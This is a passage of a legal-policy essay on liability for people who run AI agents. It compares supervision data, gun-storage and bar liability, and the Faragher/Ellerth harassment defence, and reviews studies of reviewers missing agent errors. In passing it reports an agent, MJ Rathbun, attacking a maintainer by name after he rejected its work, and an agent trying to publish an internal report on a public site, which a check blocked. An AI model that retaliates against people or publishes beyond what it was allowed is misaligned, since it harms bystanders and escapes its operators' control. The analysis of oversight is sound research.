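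The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. The threshold for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from less than 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to more than 45 minutes by January 2026. The recorded activity of the agent MJ Rathbun lasted 59 hours, with timers to restart it, so a typical Claude Code session is a poor guide to how people supervise that kind of agent.

Anthropic also analysed 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. About 73 percent seemed to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8 percent seemed irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Humans were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. A Claude model classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true shares with a human involved are probably lower.

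Later figures show even less step-by-step approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and users who did receive permission requests approved 97 percent of them. In August, Anthropic changed the default for individual and team subscribers so that an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action. A claimant would find it harder to argue that a careful operator approves every action when a leading developer recommends automated review instead.

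Professionally built agents seem to get closer supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues' study of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields. In 68 percent of them, the agent took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 74 percent relied mainly on people to evaluate the work.

There is less evidence on hobbyists. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 73,093 Reddit posts in which people described using OpenClaw between January and April 2026. Only about 3 percent were mainly about approvals and other points where the user can step in, compared with 13 percent about what the agent consumed and cost. Many users kept giving their agents more access, including one who was arranging a phone number and a debit card for their agent. People who post on Reddit may not be typical,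 and a post does not show how closely its writer watches the agent.

Posting times offer a more direct clue. OpenClaw agents wake on a timer, and *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), the Tsinghua University study of the social network for agents, measured how regularly 9,838 of them posted. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each agent's posts by the average gap. The result was below 0.5 for 15.3 percent of agents, whose regular posting suggests that they ran on their timers. It was above 1 for 54.8 percent, which suggests that a person often prompted them. These are shares of agents rather than of all activity, and a person who prompts an agent may neither write its posts nor read them.

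Li also cites a security firm's finding that about 17,000 human accounts controlled Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Many of these agents may never have been active, since anyone could register them in bulk, but nobody can read the output of 88 active agents with much care.

Many OpenClaw operators also ignore the documentation's basic security advice not to expose the program's control page directly to the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 exposed copies on 31 January 2026, although most required an access token. The security firm SecurityScorecard soon found 40,214 and judged 63 percent of the deployments it observed vulnerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Constantinescu (2026) reported in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*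 that the count had passed 135,000 by 12 February. These scans measure security, not supervision, but an outsider who takes over an agent can make it publish anything.

### Gun storage laws and bars

Child access prevention laws hold gun owners responsible if they fail to store a gun securely and a child gets it or could get it. By January 2025, 35 states and the District of Columbia had some version of these laws. Many impose criminal penalties instead of damages, but like negligent entrustment, they blame one person for leaving a dangerous thing within reach of another.

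*Preventable tragedies* compares rates of unintentional shootings by children in states with different gun storage laws, adjusting for gun ownership and population. The last column of the table gives the closest equivalent for AI operators.

| When the law applies | Rate compared with states without a storage law | Closest rule for AI operators |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever an unsecured gun is out of the owner's possession | 72% lower | Duty to review posts, even if no harm follows |
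| When a child is likely to get the gun | 41% lower | Duty to act once harm is likely |
| When a child does get the gun | 24% lower | Liability for carelessness that leads to harm |
| Only when the owner intentionally or recklessly gives a child access | 6% higher, which could easily be chance | Liability only for knowing or reckless publication |

An economist would expect this pattern. The more clearly a law requires a precaution in advance, the fewer shootings there are, and a law limited to reckless owners makes no visible difference. However, states that pass strict storage laws may also have more cautious gun owners or other gun laws that reduce shootings. The 72 percent figure is also imprecise, since the data fit anything from 46 to 85 percent.

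MacAllister, Miller and Swanson (2025), in *The effect of child access prevention laws on adolescent suicide*, show that such comparisons can be misleading. They re-examined a study by Kivisto and colleagues, in which the rate of firearm suicide among adolescents was 13 percent lower under child access prevention laws. The rate of suicide by other methods was lower too, by 9 percent, although a gun storage law should hardly affect it. Something else about these states probably explains part of both differences.

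To remove that part, MacAllister and colleagues in effect divide the ratio for firearm suicides (0.87 of the rate expected without the laws) by the ratio for other suicides (0.913). The result is 0.95, a reduction of only 5 percent. When they compare with firearm suicides among adults instead, the reduction is 8 percent. Neither reduction is statistically distinguishable from zero.

Ignorance of the law may be one reason for the small effect. MacAllister and colleagues cite survey research in which about half of gun owners did not know whether their state had such a law. Owners in states with one were no more likely to lock up their guns.

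Hobbyists who run AI agents are unlikely to be better informed about the law than gun owners, and the case law on their position is much less clear. But an agent program could explain the rule during set-up and offer to hold posts for review, while the owner of a gun already in a drawer gets no such reminder. Liability may also change operators' behaviour more, because many gun owners already want to protect the children in their own homes, whereas an agent's victims are usually strangers to its operator.

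Bars are more like companies that run agents. In many states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable for harm he causes, and its owner has to rely on staff to notice that he is drunk. *Latest Approaches to Preventing Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism*, a review from 2000, reports breath tests in which about a third of customers leaving bars were over the legal limit. Server training had mixed results, though some studies found that it changed how staff served alcohol. These results concern training, not liability, but they suggest that telling staff to watch for trouble does not always work.

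The rental industry claimed that vehicle owners' liability drove some carmakers out of leasing in New York. The claim suggests that liability reduced leasing, but not that it made companies choose their customers more carefully. It also comes from an industry that wanted the liability removed.

### The harassment defence in *Faragher* and *Ellerth*

American law on workplace harassment combines vicarious liability with a defence for good supervision, so it is the closest existing model for a rule that would excuse careful AI operators. The Supreme Court created the defence in June 1998 in two cases under the federal statute against job discrimination.

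In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton*, a lifeguard sued the city because two supervisors had repeatedly touched her and made lewd remarks. In *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, a saleswoman said that a manager had made advances and threatened her career, though he never carried out the threats. She knew the company had a policy against harassment but had not reported him.

The Court held that an employer is vicariously liable when a supervisor harasses an employee. If the supervisor used official power against the victim, for instance by dismissing or demoting her, the employer has no defence. Otherwise it can escape liability by proving both of the following:

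- It took reasonable care to prevent harassment and to correct it promptly.
- The employee unreasonably failed to use the employer's complaint procedure or to avoid the harm in some other way.

Boca Raton could not meet the first requirement. It had never distributed its policy to the beach staff, and the policy included no assurance that they could bypass a harassing supervisor when they complained. Burlington got a chance to prove the defence in the lower court.

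The first requirement would work well for AI agents because, like the German rule for animals kept for business, it makes the person with the records prove careful supervision. The second would work poorly because an employee can learn about a complaint procedure at work, but Shambaugh had no relationship with the operator and no obvious way to reach them. A legislature that borrowed the defence should drop the second requirement, or apply it only if the agent's posts clearly told people how to contact a human.

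### What Dobbin and Kalev found

The Court's rulings rewarded programmes that most companies already had. By 1998, 95 percent had grievance procedures and about three quarters offered harassment training, according to *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019). There was little evidence that either worked. In surveys of federal employees, 42 percent of women reported recent harassment in 1980, when such programmes were almost unknown. The figure was still 42 percent in 1987, after three quarters of federal workers had received training, and it was 44 percent in 1994.

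The sociologists Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev studied 805 private employers, using data from 1971 to 2002. Harassment is hard to measure directly because a good anti-harassment programme can increase complaints, so they looked at the share of women in management, reasoning that harassment makes women leave. They compared each workplace before and after it introduced a programme, controlling for its other personnel policies and for trends in its state and industry.

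In *Why Sexual Harassment Programs Backfire* (2020), Dobbin and Kalev describe the results for a general audience and call the programmes that the Supreme Court favoured "managerial snake oil". After companies introduced employee training that listed forbidden behaviour, the share of white women in management fell by more than 5 percent, and other groups of women made no gains. Grievance procedures did the most damage in companies with the fewest women managers, where the share of African American women in management fell by 14 percent and the shares of Latina and Asian American women fell by 10 percent each.

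They attribute much of the harm from grievance procedures to retaliation. In one survey of federal workers, two thirds of the women who reported their harassers then faced retaliation. Employee training may have failed because it treated men as suspects and made some of them defensive.

Training that taught managers to recognise early signs of harassment and intervene had better results. After companies introduced it, the share of white women in management rose by more than 6 percent, with gains of 5 percent for African American and Asian American women and 2 percent for Latinas.

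The study has a strong design for its subject, but it does not measure harassment directly, and women leave management for many other reasons. Companies also chose when to introduce these programmes, and some may have done so because conditions were getting worse. Most of the data predate the 1998 rulings, which applied to every employer in the United States at once. The study is therefore good evidence of the programmes' effects, but not of how the legal defence changed employers' behaviour.

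### Operators who review for show

Anti-harassment programmes became almost universal and won the approval of courts without solving the problem of harassment. If judges accepted approval buttons and complaints addresses as proof of care, these measures could also become common without solving the problem of AI agents that defame or harass people.

Courts could avoid this by asking for results. An operator's records can show how many posts the reviewer rejected, how long each decision took and what happened after complaints. The operator could also insert a few invented accusations among the drafts and count how many the reviewer stops. Employers cannot easily test a harassment programme this way, but a test with AI-written drafts would be cheap and harm nobody if the test drafts could not be published.

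The finding that harassment training can make people defensive does not carry over to AI agents. Retaliation is a more realistic danger. MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh because he had rejected its work, and if an operator lets such an agent answer complaints, it may attack the victim again. Complaints should go to a human so that victims can avoid the agent that harassed them. Boca Raton made the mistake of not giving employees a way around their harasser.

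An independent office may be better still. Dobbin and Kalev describe one that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set up in 1973 to hear complaints in confidence. By the early 1980s it was receiving 500 complaints a year, and more than 90 percent of the people who used it wanted an informal process. A hosting platform such as GitHub could do something similar by passing complaints to anonymous operators without revealing who complained.

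### How often human reviewers miss errors

An operator who wants to supervise an agent well may still fail to. For its August report, Anthropic hired a research vendor to recruit 1,053 paid testers for a programming study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

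Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that the check had missed. Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it published the study to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Willison agrees that people get tired of approving actions but points out that the check let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

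Smaller university studies support the finding about people. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic tests did not reveal. Participants missed 43 of 71 hidden errors, even though the researchers had warned them that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

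Participants were more careful after an obvious failure, but only briefly. They caught a hidden error half the time when the tests had failed in the task just before, but only one time in eleven when a task with correct code came in between. The samples were very small, but the results suggest that an operator's alarm after a bad incident may not last.

Feedback may help for longer. Participants caught 28 percent of hidden errors in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing the results of their earlier work, though practice could explain some of the improvement. Skilled programmers did better than beginners, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than those with less.

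Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found signs of the same problem outside the laboratory. They followed 400 people who regularly reviewed code from AI agents for open-source projects in 2025. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. The approval rate for human-written code fell in the same projects during the first half of the year, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall. But the study had no direct measure of code quality, and agents improved during 2025, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved.

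More information about an agent's work does not necessarily improve supervision. In three user studies, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues found that people who checked a detailed record of an agent's steps missed small but important errors (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). Displays that focused on the steps gave useful context but could make people trust the agent too much. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reading only the final output is unreliable too, and that people need to supervise an agent while it works.

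These results suggest that the invented example was optimistic. In that example, reading the posts takes $5,000 of time and the expected harm is $50,000, so review is worthwhile for society only if the reader catches more than 10 percent of defamatory posts. A reader who did as well as Dissanayake's participants would catch 39 percent and prevent about $19,700 of expected harm. At the 13.6 percent rate of Anthropic's testers, review would prevent $6,800, only $1,800 more than it costs. The tired testers caught 5 percent, the rate the example assumed for someone who approves posts without reading them.

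Hostile articles may be easier to catch than bad code. Anyone reading *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story* could have seen, without checking its facts, that an agent for fixing bugs had attacked a volunteer by name. But a politely worded post with one invented detail would be at least as hard to catch as a hidden programming error, because a reviewer could not run the post to test it.

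*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal when AI output persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle, even if they are accountable for mistakes. Heavier liability would not give a reviewer more time, but it might persuade an operator to let the agent publish less.

This supports holding only the posts that mention people. Claude Code's users approved almost every request to run a command but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented. The difference suggests that people still exercise judgment over decisions that seem important, though they may have rejected many plans as a matter of taste. A reader who checks 100 posts a year is also less likely to tire than one who checks 1,000.

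An automated check could also catch publishing that nobody asked for, which a filter for names might miss. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

### Testing the effect on AI operators

These studies show how people supervise AI agents, but none compares users who face different liability rules. They therefore don't show whether the risk of paying damages would make users supervise more carefully.

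California's AB 316 would be a weak test of whether liability changes supervision, since it mostly confirmed what courts were already likely to decide. The insurance exclusions that appeared in January 2026 may offer a better one. Some companies lost libel cover for text written by AI, while similar companies with other insurers kept it. If the first group began holding more posts for review or took publishing rights away from their agents, that would suggest that the risk of paying damages affects supervision. A researcher would also have to count the false accusations that were still published, because reviewers could be approving posts without checking them.
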